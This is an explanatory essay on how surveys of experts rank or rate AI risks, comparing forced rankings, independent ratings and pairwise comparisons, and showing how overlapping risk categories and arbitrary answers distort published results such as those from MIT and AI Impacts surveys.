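The MIT researchers also showed every expert all 24 risks and asked them to choose up to three that they were most concerned would cause harm over the next five years. The experts did not rank their choices.

The researchers limited the ranking to three risks because they thought that ranking all 24 would be hard work and give unreliable results near the bottom of the list. In pilot tests, experts found it artificial to rank beyond the first few. A short list also resembles the choice officials face when they can deal with only a few problems at once.

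| Risk | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Fewer than three in ten experts chose the top-ranked risk, so "top concern" describes a minority view. The gaps between risks also amount to few people. The supplementary material lists 272 participants, but no whole number out of 272 rounds to 21.6 percent. All five figures fit a total of 213 people, which would make the counts 57, 50, 47, 46 and 46. In that case, disinformation came ahead of loss of consensus reality by one person.

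If disinformation and loss of consensus reality were counted as one risk, between 22.1 and 43.7 percent of respondents would have chosen it, depending on how many chose both. Weapons and cyberattacks had 26.8 percent, so the combined risk would lead unless at least 36 of the 213 respondents (16.9 percent) chose both. Only 47 respondents chose disinformation, so at least 36 of those 47 would also have to have chosen loss of consensus reality.

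An overlap that large seems unlikely. If the two choices were unrelated, only about 10 people would have made both. People concerned about one are probably more likely to be concerned about the other, which would raise the number. But an expert who sees them as the same problem has a reason to choose only one and use the remaining choices for other risks. The pair would therefore probably overtake weapons and cyberattacks.

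Merging only that pair would be unfair, however, because the weapons and cyberattacks item also overlaps with the dangerous capabilities item, as the researchers acknowledge. Between 26.8 and 48.4 percent of respondents chose at least one of those two. If both pairs are merged, either could lead. The 213 respondents made 103 choices from the weapons pair and 93 from the information pair, so the information pair would lead only if the number of people who chose both weapons items exceeded the number who chose both information items by more than 10.

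| Items merged | Possible share for the information pair | Possible share for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% and 21.6%, listed separately | 26.8% |
| Information pair only | 22.1% to 43.7% | 26.8% |
| Both pairs | 22.1% to 43.7% | 26.8% to 48.4%, with dangerous capabilities |

The published percentages are not enough to settle the matter. The researchers have put the study's data online, and anyone with each expert's individual choices could count how many experts made both. Even that count would not show how a single item on falsehoods would have fared.

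The top item in each survey is broad. MIT's "weapons and cyberattacks" includes cyber weapons, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while IST's "adversarial misuse" gives biological and cyber weapons as examples. The MIT list divides falsehoods among three items. Security practitioners and AI experts both put weapons first, ahead of disinformation, but part of this agreement may come from how both teams grouped the risks, which would make it weaker confirmation of the ranking.

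### How much of the difference comes from overlap

The two MIT formats produced similar results. Three risks are in the top five for both severity and concern: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization. The other two are competitive dynamics and false information for severity, and disinformation and loss of consensus reality for concern.

Overlap could plausibly explain the changes among the information risks. An expert who worries about AI and falsehoods in general can give all three items high severity scores. If she can pick only three risks, she may choose the one or two labels that best fit the example she has in mind. Whether she is thinking of an accidental error or a deliberate lie could then decide which item enters the top five, even if she considers them equally harmful.

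Overlap may also help explain why fewer experts chose competitive dynamics as a top concern than its severity ratings would suggest. An expert can rate an AI race as severe because it makes accidents and attacks more likely, then use her three choices on those consequences. But only the 68 experts who claimed knowledge of competitive dynamics rated its severity, while everyone could choose it as a concern. People who know less about the subject may have been less worried about it.

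Overreliance on AI, which ranked 8th for concern but 20th for severity, is harder to explain in this way. It includes emotional dependence on AI and unsafe trust in its advice, and it overlaps with another item, loss of human agency. Vote splitting between the two should have pushed overreliance down the list of concerns. Splits among other risks could have lifted it by a few places, but they are unlikely to explain most of the 12-place difference.

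The researchers suggest that some risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind more easily than others. Overreliance is a good candidate, since anyone who uses a chatbot or knows someone who does can imagine it. They also suggest experts may have cared about harms that the severity scale did not fully capture. The scale's ten areas of harm include deaths, financial losses, privacy and democratic norms, but none is about loneliness, emotional dependence or the loss of skills. An expert who was very concerned about overreliance could therefore find little on the scale to justify a high score.

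Likelihood may also have mattered. In the severity question, experts had to spread their points over the whole range of outcomes, so a harm that is almost certain but mild would get a low average. In the question about concern, they could choose such a harm because it was already happening. That question also did not specify whether to assume business as usual or pragmatic measures. With pragmatic measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls to 7 percent, below the 12 percent for environmental harm.

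The results don't fit the idea that experts mostly voted for their own fields. Lack of transparency isn't among the top five concerns, even though 163 experts claimed expertise in it, more than for any other risk.

Overlap can therefore explain much of the reshuffling among the information risks and perhaps some of the fall of competitive dynamics, but probably not the rise of overreliance. The published results can't show how much of the change is due to overlap, because the format, the respondents and the criterion all changed at once.

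A researcher could remove one of these differences by using the individual answers to compare each expert's three concerns with the severity scores that the same expert gave. If many experts scored weapons and dangerous capabilities equally but chose only one of them, the limit on choices would be a likely reason for the gap between the two items. Separating the effect of overlap from that of the criterion would require a new survey in which some experts choose the three most severe risks from the original list and others choose from a list that merges the related ones.

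## Rating each risk independently

Independent ratings record ties, the distances between risks and the respondent's overall level of concern, all of which a forced ranking leaves out. Suppose experts score misalignment, systems failure and AI-enabled cyberattack from 1 (no concern) to 10 (extreme concern). One expert gives them 10, 9 and 8, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1. Both would submit the same ranking, even though the first may want emergency measures and the second may see little to do. A third expert, who scores them 10, 2 and 1, would also submit that ranking, although she sees one great danger and two minor ones. A fourth gives all three risks a 7, so she would have to invent an order to complete a forced ranking.

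These losses matter for budgets because a government needs to know the level of concern to decide how much to spend on AI risk as a whole, and the differences in concern between the three risks to decide how to divide that money.

### Why ranks hide fears that go together

Ratings can also show whether the same people fear several risks. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years has reason to worry more about all three than someone who expects progress to stall. The made-up scores below represent three alarmed experts and three calm ones.

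| Expert | Misalignment | Systems failure | AI-enabled cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The six experts' scores for misalignment and systems failure have a correlation of 0.92, as do their scores for each of the other two pairs of risks. If the experts rank the risks instead, the correlation between the ranks of any two risks is −0.5. A reader of the rankings might conclude that people who fear misalignment tend not to fear systems failure, when in fact they tend to fear both.

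The negative figure comes from arithmetic. Each person's positions on a list of *k* items add up to *k*(*k* + 1)/2, which is 6 for three items and 66 for eleven. Since everyone has the same total, its variance is zero. But the variance of a total also equals the sum of the items' variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. If each item has variance σ² and the average correlation between items is *r*, then

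*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*σ² = 0, so *r* = −1/(*k* − 1).

When experts rank three items and the ranks have equal variances, the correlation between any two items' ranks is −0.5 whatever the experts believe. On longer lists the average correlation is closer to zero, at −0.1 for eleven items and about −0.04 for 24, and some pairs can have positive correlations if others are negative enough to offset them. Unequal variances also allow positive correlations. But a positive correlation between ranks means only that two risks tend to move up or down the list together relative to the rest. An expert who becomes equally more worried about every risk still gives the same ranking.

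Psychologists met the same problem in personality tests that make people choose between equally flattering statements. In 2011 Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published a repair, the Thurstonian item-response model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats a ranking as a set of pairwise choices, so an order of three items becomes three choices. Each item *i* has a hidden value for the respondent:

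*t*ᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

Here μᵢ is the item's average value, η is the respondent's level of the trait behind the item, λᵢ is how strongly the item depends on that trait, and εᵢ is random variation. The respondent puts *i* above *j* when *t*ᵢ is greater than *t*ⱼ. The model uses many such choices to estimate each person's traits on a scale that allows comparisons between people.

The model cannot estimate a respondent's general alarm about AI from one ordinary list of risks. Let η be that alarm, and suppose it raises the value of every risk equally, so every loading λ is the same. When the respondent compares two risks, λη appears on both sides and cancels out. The model can work for personality tests because several statements measure each trait, and they depend on it to different degrees and sometimes in opposite directions. A list of AI risks usually has one item per risk, and alarm raises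 them all.

A survey designer could add a benchmark, such as a severe influenza pandemic, that experts judge independently of their alarm about AI. The alarmed expert might then rank all three AI risks above it and the calm expert all three below. The ranking would show something about how concerned each expert is, but not how far above or below the benchmark they place each risk.

### Arbitrary answers and how to correct for them

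An expert who cannot separate two overlapping risks still has to put one of them higher. She might choose at random or leave them in the order the survey listed them. Keeping the survey's order distorts the results more than choosing at random if every expert sees the same order, as in the IST survey.

Suppose 100 experts rank three risks from most to least dangerous. Seventy think carefully and divide evenly among the six possible orders, so each risk has a mean rank of 2 among them. The other 30 leave the risks in the order they were listed. The first risk on the list then has a mean rank of (70 × 2 + 30 × 1) / 100 = 1.7, the second has 2.0 and the third has 2.3. The results would appear to show a clear order of danger, but the differences would come entirely from the order of the list.

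Showing the items to each person in a different random order removes this advantage, but the arbitrary answers remain. They are now spread evenly over the possible orders, which moves every mean rank towards the middle. In *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, the political scientists Atsusaka and Kim show how to measure and remove this effect. They also looked at 28 studies with ranking questions, published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2023, and found that only three mentioned possible measurement errors.

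Researchers asked 1,082 American adults to rank their political party, race, gender and religion by importance to their identity. They also asked an "anchor" question with a known answer, in which people ordered household, neighbourhood, city or town, and state from smallest to largest. They shuffled the items in both questions.

On the anchor question, 754 people, or 69.7 percent, gave the correct order. Some of them were probably right by chance, since a random ordering of four items is correct one time in 24. If a share *q* of people answer at random and everyone else answers correctly, the share of correct answers is (1 − *q*) + *q*/24. Setting this equal to 0.697 gives *q* = 0.316, so about 32 percent of the answers were random.

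Responses to the identity question are separate evidence that some answers were arbitrary, since 8.8 percent of people left the items in the order shown and 6.7 percent exactly reversed them. Because the items were shuffled, every pattern on the screen would have been equally common, at 4.2 percent, if everyone had answered from conviction.

A researcher can correct a mean rank by removing the contribution of random answers. With four items, random answers average 2.5, so the observed mean is 0.684 times the mean among people who answered properly plus 0.316 times 2.5. An item with an observed mean rank of 3.0 would have a corrected mean rank of (3.0 − 0.79) / 0.684, or about 3.2. In Atsusaka and Kim's data, the correction widened the gap between gender, the most important identity on average, and party, the least important, by about half. In the raw data, party had looked roughly as important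 as race.

The correction assumes that people answer at random equally often in both questions. Atsusaka and Kim place the two questions side by side to make this plausible, and they prefer their method to dropping people who fail an attention check. Results on two such checks in their survey correlated at only 0.25, so carelessness on one question only weakly predicts carelessness on the next.

Experts who volunteer for a survey about their own field may be more careful than the general public. Real elections give some reason to think that motivation helps. Atsusaka's *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* warns that some people rank in geometric patterns, and estimates that 0.6 to 3 percent of voters follow the order on the ballot. That estimate doesn't include other kinds of arbitrary answers.

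When risks overlap, the harder problem is determining why an expert answers at random. Correcting for random answers helps if she misread the instructions, because her answer doesn't reflect her real opinion. But if she sees no difference between the risks, a random answer fairly expresses her indifference. Atsusaka and Kim show that when all the random answers come from indifferent people, the uncorrected results describe the whole population. Correcting them would make the group look more decided than it is. A forced ranking can't distinguish confusion from indifference, whereas a rating lets an indifferent expert give two risks the same score.

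### Ratings and rankings of the same values

One argument for ranking is that a respondent who can give two risks the same score can also give all of them the top score, which doesn't help an official who can address only a few. A ranking forces the respondent to prioritize, as the official must. It also removes differences in how people use a scale, because someone who calls every risk "extreme" and someone who never does must both use each position once.

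Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, tested how much the format matters, using the 1980 General Social Survey of American adults. According to *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on the experiment, the survey randomly assigned people to rank or rate 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. The ranking group chose the three most desirable qualities and the best of those three, then the three least important and the least important of all. The rating group scored each quality from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 973 parents.

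As groups, the two sets of parents agreed almost completely. In both formats, honesty came first and "acting as a boy or girl should" came last. The correlation between the two orders was 0.966, where 1 means identical. A researcher who wants only the average order can therefore get much the same one from ratings, at least when the items differ as clearly as honesty and neatness. The report also cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long as rating.

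In the rankings, parents who favoured self-direction (curiosity, good judgement, responsibility) tended to put less weight on conformity (obedience, manners, neatness). But in the ratings, all 13 qualities correlated positively with each other, and parents who valued self-direction tended to value conformity too (the underlying scores had a correlation of 0.68).

Part of the opposition in the rankings arises because ranking one item higher pushes others lower. The report used a statistical model that allows for this, but by its own account the model fitted the data poorly. Its main argument for ranking was that education, occupation, income, race and religion together explained 44 percent of the variation in the contrast between self-direction and conformity when parents ranked, but only 27 percent when they rated. The report found it "difficult to reject ranking methods in favor of ratings",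 but warned against applying the result to other subjects.

The report treats the positive correlations among ratings as a nuisance, caused by parents who mark everything high or everything low. With AI risks, the same pattern in experts' ratings could reflect their beliefs about the risks. An expert who scores every risk high may tend to give high scores, or she may expect AI to transform the world in three years. A ranking would hide how high her scores are overall, whichever explanation is true.

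One way to separate differences in opinion from differences in how experts use the scale is to have everyone score the same short stories, known as anchoring vignettes. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* for surveys in which people interpret identical questions differently. Suppose two experts read about the water company whose AI system ran the pumps at too low a pressure, and one scores the incident 8 while the other scores it 4. If they also give systems failure an 8 and a 4, they may hold the same view of that risk but use the scale differently. The method works only if they agree on how bad the incident was, and a more alarmed expert may really think it was worse.

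Later research complicates the case for ranking. In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988), Krosnick and Alwin returned to the question of why ratings and rankings produce different correlations. One possible cause is respondents who give most items the same score, and the evidence that Pasek and Krosnick cite suggests that there can be many of them. If these respondents are the cause, better questions could improve ratings without forcing anyone to rank.

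Other research favours ratings. The 1985 project's review of earlier work found that rankings were slightly more stable when people answered twice, but that ratings were somewhat better at predicting other answers. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) also reported evidence that ratings are more valid. Most of this research concerns personal values, so it does not show which format works better for judgements about future disasters.

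Researchers have also tried having people rank the items before rating them, hoping they will then use more of the scale. In a test with college students and their parents, this reduced tied and bunched scores among the students but not among the parents. A survey on AI risks could reverse the order by asking experts to rate the risks and then say which of their top-scoring risks should come first, with "no difference" as an allowed answer. An expert who gave both misalignment and cyberattack a 10 could then leave them tied unless she had a reason to put one first.

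### Eleven AI scenarios on one scale of concern

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest set of independent AI risk ratings among these surveys. Its October 2023 survey included 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those reached. A random half of the sample, 1,345 people, rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme.

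| Scenario | Share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The five shares add up to 382 percent, so the average respondent considered 3.8 of the five scenarios at least a substantial concern. If *p* is the share who rated four or five of them that way, the average cannot exceed 3 + 2*p*, so *p* is at least 41 percent. In a top-three question, all of those respondents would have had to leave out at least one scenario they took seriously.

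The scenarios overlap heavily. An authoritarian government that floods social media with AI-generated videos before a referendum is spreading false information, manipulating opinion and controlling a population at once. Two other scenarios both begin with the near-full automation of labour. In one, people lose economic power, and in the other, they struggle to find meaning, but a society could easily suffer both.

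Misalignment also appears twice. In one scenario, a powerful AI system whose goals were set incorrectly causes a catastrophe. In the other, powerful AI systems that pursue the wrong goals leave people with less say over decisions. A single system could do both. AI-enabled cyberattack and systems failure have no separate scenarios, so the survey cannot show how misalignment, cyberattack and systems failure compare.

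The misalignment scenarios came seventh and tenth of eleven by the share of researchers who expressed extreme concern. More than 30 percent of respondents rated each scenario a substantial or extreme concern. A forced ranking with the same order would have made misalignment look like a minor worry. In another part of the survey, 38 percent put at least a 10 percent chance on extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, from AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

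Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have found a scenario concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their answers don't show which. Falsehoods may therefore have drawn the most concern because respondents could already see them spreading in 2023, and a misaligned superhuman system may have drawn less because many respondents thought it unlikely.

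AI Impacts, the research group that ran the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, links to the anonymised responses on its page about the survey. Anyone can therefore check whether the researchers who feared one misalignment scenario also feared the other, and whether they feared engineered viruses as well. Asking the researchers to rank the eleven scenarios would have biased that test.

The ratings are now three years old. The group ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon. Most questions have stayed almost identical between waves, so later ratings could show whether concern about a scenario has risen or fallen. Repeated rankings couldn't show this, because a risk can drop from second to fourth even if everyone becomes more worried about it.

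### Problems that ratings leave in place

Even when experts score each risk separately, they can interpret the same item differently, with some including overlapping risks and others excluding them. Designers can catch some of these differences by asking test respondents to think aloud, as AI Impacts did, but respondents can still give inconsistent answers.

In an earlier version of "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), one group of respondents gave a mean probability of 16.2 percent that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a mean probability of 19.4 percent that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with means of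 15.7 and 20.5 percent. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, as the description of Linda did for the feminist bank teller.

Respondents can also treat near-identical events as very different ones. Grace and colleagues asked some published AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. The definitions may not explain the whole 69-year gap, because the two sets of questions differed in other ways. For example, the question about occupations followed several about particular jobs. Small differences between "loss of control" and "misalignment" could similarly change how researchers score those risks.

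Adding up scores by theme creates a different error. Suppose an expert gives cyberattacks a 9 and falsehoods a 6. If the list divides falsehoods into accidental errors, deliberate disinformation and personalised feeds, and she gives each a 6, the total for falsehoods is 18. Someone comparing totals would then report that she worries twice as much about falsehoods as about cyberattacks. Each score is reasonable on its own, but the total counts some of the same harm three times. Averaging the scores within each theme would avoid this inflation, but the average could fall whenever a designer added a minor item.

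The points on a scale may not mean the same thing for different harms. One of the eleven scenarios is that people spend less time with each other because they spend more time with AI. Another is a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals. A respondent might mark both "substantial", judging the first against other social problems and the second against other dangers to humanity. Vignettes can help to compare people who use a scale differently, but they don't establish how many years of loneliness are as bad as one death. Written definitions can set such an equivalence. On the MIT study's scale, for example, a single casualty and a $100 million loss both count as substantial harm. Experts may still reject that equivalence and score by their own.

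Finally, ranking risks by their average scores brings back many of the problems that ratings were supposed to avoid. Averages treat the steps on a scale as equal. On the MIT scale, a risk that is certain to be substantial has a mean severity of 3, and so does one with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. The first would kill fewer than a hundred people, while the second could have an even chance of killing more than a million.

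Ranking risks by the share of respondents who gave a particular answer has similar problems. In the survey of AI authors, dangerous groups ranked above economic inequality, by 73 to 71 percent, when Grace and colleagues counted both "substantial" and "extreme" answers. Inequality ranked higher when they counted only "extreme" answers. Both orders are valid, but a table with only one of them would suggest that the researchers had agreed on which danger was greater. Grace and colleagues also include a chart of all four answers for each scenario, which lets readers see how close the two are.

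## Pairwise comparisons and best-worst choices

Like a forced ranking, a pairwise comparison makes respondents choose, but only between two risks at a time. If a respondent judges by likelihood and considers only those two risks, she will make the same choice whether she reads them inclusively or exclusively. Much of this protection against ambiguity disappears when a researcher combines many pairs into one ranking.

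### From choices to scores

After asking about many pairs, the researcher counts how often respondents chose each risk over each of the others, then looks for the set of scores, one per risk, that best fits those counts.

Louis Thurstone gave this method its theory in 1927. He proposed that a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, so when two items are close she will sometimes choose the one with the lower value. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that researchers still use widely. If risk *i* has score *a* and risk *j* has score *b*, the chance that a respondent chooses *i* is

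P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

where exp(*a*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *a*. Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent.

Suppose systems failure has a score of 0, cyberattack 0.69 and misalignment 1.10. Since exp(0) = 1, exp(0.69) is about 2 and exp(1.10) is about 3, the model predicts that 2/3 of respondents will choose cyberattack over systems failure, 3/5 will choose misalignment over cyberattack, and 3/4 will choose misalignment over systems failure. Researchers estimate the scores from the observed shares. If only half of respondents chose misalignment over systems failure and the other two shares stayed the same, no set of scores would match all three shares, and the fitted scores would be a compromise among them.

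Predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them. Pairwise comparisons, like rankings, therefore can't show an expert's overall level of alarm. They can also fail to show how strongly groups disagree. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that when two people have different scores, no method can always recover the average of those scores from pairwise choices, even with unlimited data.

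### Why shared incidents cancel

Let A be the event that an incident is a systems failure and B the event that it is a cyberattack. Each probability has a part that the two share:

P(A) = P(A without B) + P(A and B)

P(B) = P(B without A) + P(A and B)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the shared part:

P(A) − P(B) = P(A without B) − P(B without A)

The left side compares the two risks on the inclusive reading, and the right side on the exclusive reading. The two sides are equal, so the same risk ranks higher on both readings.

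Of the hundred imagined incidents, 64 are systems failures and 58 are cyberattacks, so systems failure leads by 6. Excluding the 28 that are both leaves 36 and 30, the same lead. On the full list of three, however, the exclusive reading put cyberattack ahead by 22 to 20. The respondent then also excludes incidents that involve misalignment, which removes 16 more systems failures but only 8 more cyberattacks. Including misalignment in the list therefore reverses the order of the other two, although neither is being compared with misalignment.

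Shared incidents don't cancel under the root-cause and final-event readings, because these readings assign each one to only one of the two risks. The table below gives the counts for each pair, using the same assumptions as before: misalignment starts any incident it is part of, cyberattacks come before systems failures, and a respondent considers only which of the two risks came first or last.

| Reading | Systems failure against cyberattack | Systems failure against misalignment | Cyberattack against misalignment |
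|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 64 to 58 | 64 to 44 | 58 to 44 |
| Exclusive | 36 to 30 | 34 to 14 | 36 to 22 |
| Root-cause | 36 to 58 | 34 to 44 | 36 to 44 |
| Final-event | 64 to 30 | 64 to 14 | 58 to 22 |

Misalignment loses both of its comparisons under three of the readings and wins both under the root-cause reading. Researchers who want experts' views on misalignment therefore still have to tell them how to count incidents that began with it.

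Respondents must also read both items the same way. Someone who counts every cyberattack but counts only the systems failures that involve no attack would favour cyberattack by 58 to 36. A specialist might do this without noticing, because she knows how many kinds of incident her own subject covers.

The respondent also has to consider each pair without thinking of the other risks. If the introduction names all the risks, or if she has already answered twenty pairs, she may leave out incidents that also belong to a risk she saw earlier. In the life-satisfaction experiment, a sentence announcing the two questions together was enough to make people leave out their marriage when rating their life. Asking each expert about only one or two pairs would reduce the problem, but few surveys can recruit enough experts for that.

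The result extends to expected harm, because harm adds up across incidents. If each incident that involves misalignment does three units of harm and each of the others does one, systems failure leads cyberattack by 22 units on both readings: 124 to 102 on the inclusive reading and 68 to 46 on the exclusive one.

Average severity doesn't add up in this way. Suppose ten incidents are both systems failures and cyberattacks and kill 100 people each. Ten more are only systems failures and kill 10 each, and 90 more are only cyberattacks and kill 20 each. On the inclusive reading, the average systems failure kills 55 people and the average cyberattack kills 28. Without the shared incidents, the averages are 10 and 20, so the order reverses. Neglect and personal worry don't add up across incidents either, so the cancellation doesn't guarantee that the order stays the same when a question asks which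 risk is "more worrying".

### How similar risks distort the scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each risk a single score, regardless of what it is compared with. It is Luce's rule applied to two items, and it handles similar items poorly for the same reason that Luce's rule fails with the red and blue buses. People may find it easy to choose between two forms of misuse because one is plainly a worse version of the other, but find either one hard to compare with misalignment, and a single score per risk can't represent both facts.

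In the example, 55 of 100 experts fear misalignment more than misuse, and all 100 consider one form of misuse, A1, worse than another, A2. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.53 for A1, 0 for misalignment and −0.99 for A2. These scores predict that 63 percent of experts would choose A1 over misalignment, but only 45 percent did.

Mean rank led to the same error with the same experts, for a similar reason. Procaccia and colleagues explain that the scores rank items by average win rate, a measure close to the Borda count. A1 wins 72.5 percent of its comparisons on average, and misalignment wins 55 percent. But a researcher with pairwise data can see the mistake by checking the model's predictions against the actual shares, and can report that misalignment beat both forms of misuse.

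Adding a near-copy of one risk can change the order of two risks that don't resemble it. Suppose 60 percent of experts choose cyberattack over misalignment, 55 percent choose cyberattack over disinformation, and 70 percent choose misalignment over disinformation. Cyberattack's average win rate is 57.5 percent and misalignment's is 55 percent. The designer then adds "false information", which does as well as disinformation against the other two and ties with it. Misalignment now has a 70 percent win rate against two risks instead of one, so its average rises to 60 percent, while cyberattack's falls to 56.7 percent. Misalignment ranks first, although most experts still choose cyberattack over it.

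Procaccia and colleagues study this effect in the training of language models, where developers fit scores to people's choices between pairs of answers. In a simulation, an AI model wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of judge, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Descriptions that stressed romance scored highest at first, but ones that stressed art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions. The researchers designed the simulation to show that the problem can happen, and they say it doesn't show how often it does.

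Their remedy gives less weight to items that closely resemble others. If disinformation and false information each count as half an opponent, cyberattack returns to first place. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents the same kind of weighting and notes that comparisons among near-copies add little new information. The guarantee covers only items that people value almost equally, so it doesn't cover A1 and A2, which every expert tells apart. Halving their weights would leave A1 in first place. Someone also has to decide how similar two risks are. Procaccia and colleagues measured the distance between texts by computer, but two risks can have very different descriptions and still share most of their incidents.

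### Rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process

Decision analysts argued for a long time about copies of options in the analytic hierarchy process, another method that uses pairs. In this method, developed by Thomas Saaty, a person compares options two at a time under several criteria and says how many times better one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. The original version converts these answers into shares that add up to 1 under each criterion, then ranks the options by a weighted average of their shares. Belton and Gear (1983) showed in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* that adding a copy of an option can reverse the order of existing options.

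Suppose an expert considers cyberattack three times as likely as misalignment, but misalignment four times as severe, and weights the two criteria equally. The list then gains "loss of control", which she regards as the same risk as misalignment.

| | Likelihood share | Severity share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, two items | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.475 |
| Misalignment, two items | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.525 |
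| Cyberattack, three items | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Misalignment, three items | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

Misalignment led before the addition and trails after it, because it now splits its large share for severity with its copy.

Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reply that such reversals are sometimes right. They borrow a story about a woman who slightly prefers one of two hats. When the shop assistant brings out another hat identical to her favourite, she buys the one she liked less, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Where uniqueness doesn't matter, they recommend the "ideal mode", which gives the best option under each criterion a 1 and scores the others relative to it. In the example, misalignment would then score 0.67 and cyberattack 0.63, with or without the copy.

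The analytic hierarchy process, which scores options from pairwise comparisons, can reverse the ranking of two options when a copy of one is added. This makes sense for hats, which can lose their appeal when they become common. But a danger doesn't become less serious because a survey lists it twice, so a survey of risks that used this method would need its "ideal mode", in which adding a copy doesn't change the ranking of the other options.

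### When the majority goes round in a circle

Pairwise majorities can contradict each other even when each expert is consistent. Suppose three experts accept the table of a hundred incidents and keep the whole list in mind. The first reads cyberattack exclusively and every other risk inclusively. The second reads misalignment inclusively and every other risk exclusively. The third reads every risk exclusively.

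| Expert | Systems failure | Cyberattack | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only cyberattack exclusively | 64 | 22 | 44 |
| Reads only misalignment inclusively | 20 | 22 | 44 |
| Reads everything exclusively | 20 | 22 | 6 |

Two of the three experts rank cyberattack above systems failure, two rank systems failure above misalignment, and two rank misalignment above cyberattack. The experts agree about every incident and differ only in what they think each term covers, but the Bradley-Terry model would give all three risks the same score, as if the experts considered them equal. If they considered each pair in isolation, the cycle would disappear and systems failure would beat both other risks.

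A single expert can also give cyclic answers, rating risk A above B, B above C, and C above A, perhaps because she judged one pair by likelihood and the next by severity. A forced ranking would hide this because it makes her put the risks in a single order. Pairwise answers show the contradiction, so a researcher can ask her about it.

### Long lists and wiki surveys

The 24 risks on the MIT list make 276 pairs. At ten seconds a pair, an expert would need 46 minutes to answer them all, so researchers usually give each person a sample. If each of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had answered 30 pairs, every pair would have received about 30 answers. The margin of error for one pair would be about 18 percentage points, so a researcher would have to rely on the fitted model, which handles similar items poorly, to get a usable ranking.

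Salganik and Levy (2012) take sampling much further in *Wiki surveys*. Their website, All Our Ideas, shows people random pairs for as long as they like and lets them add items for others to judge. The New York City Mayor's Office used it in 2010 and 2011 to ask for ideas to make the city greener. The survey began with 25 ideas, and residents proposed 464 more, of which the office accepted 244. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from residents. One was to let ships plug into the electricity grid in port. The office said its own staff might not have prioritised this idea because it cut across two policy areas.

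The survey is adaptive and shows pairs with few answers more often, which helps new ideas catch up. The 269 ideas make 36,046 pairs, but the 1,436 respondents gave only 31,893 answers, fewer than one per pair on average. Salganik and Levy therefore use a model in Thurstone's tradition to estimate how much each person values each idea, including ideas that person never saw. An idea's score is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to another randomly chosen idea.

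That score depends on the other ideas in the pool. Adding ten weak variants of one idea would raise the score of any idea that beats them easily. The Mayor's Office rejected duplicates, but overlap is harder to remove from a list of AI risks. "Misalignment" and "dangerous capabilities" overlap without being duplicates, so a check for duplicates would keep both.

A more selective sampler might mostly show pairs whose order is most uncertain. Overlapping risks would probably come up often, since the incidents they share tend to bring their scores together. For example, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" had the same mean severity in the MIT study. Experts would then spend much of their time on distinctions they find hard to make. Salganik and Levy warn that people may not enjoy answering the most informative pairs.

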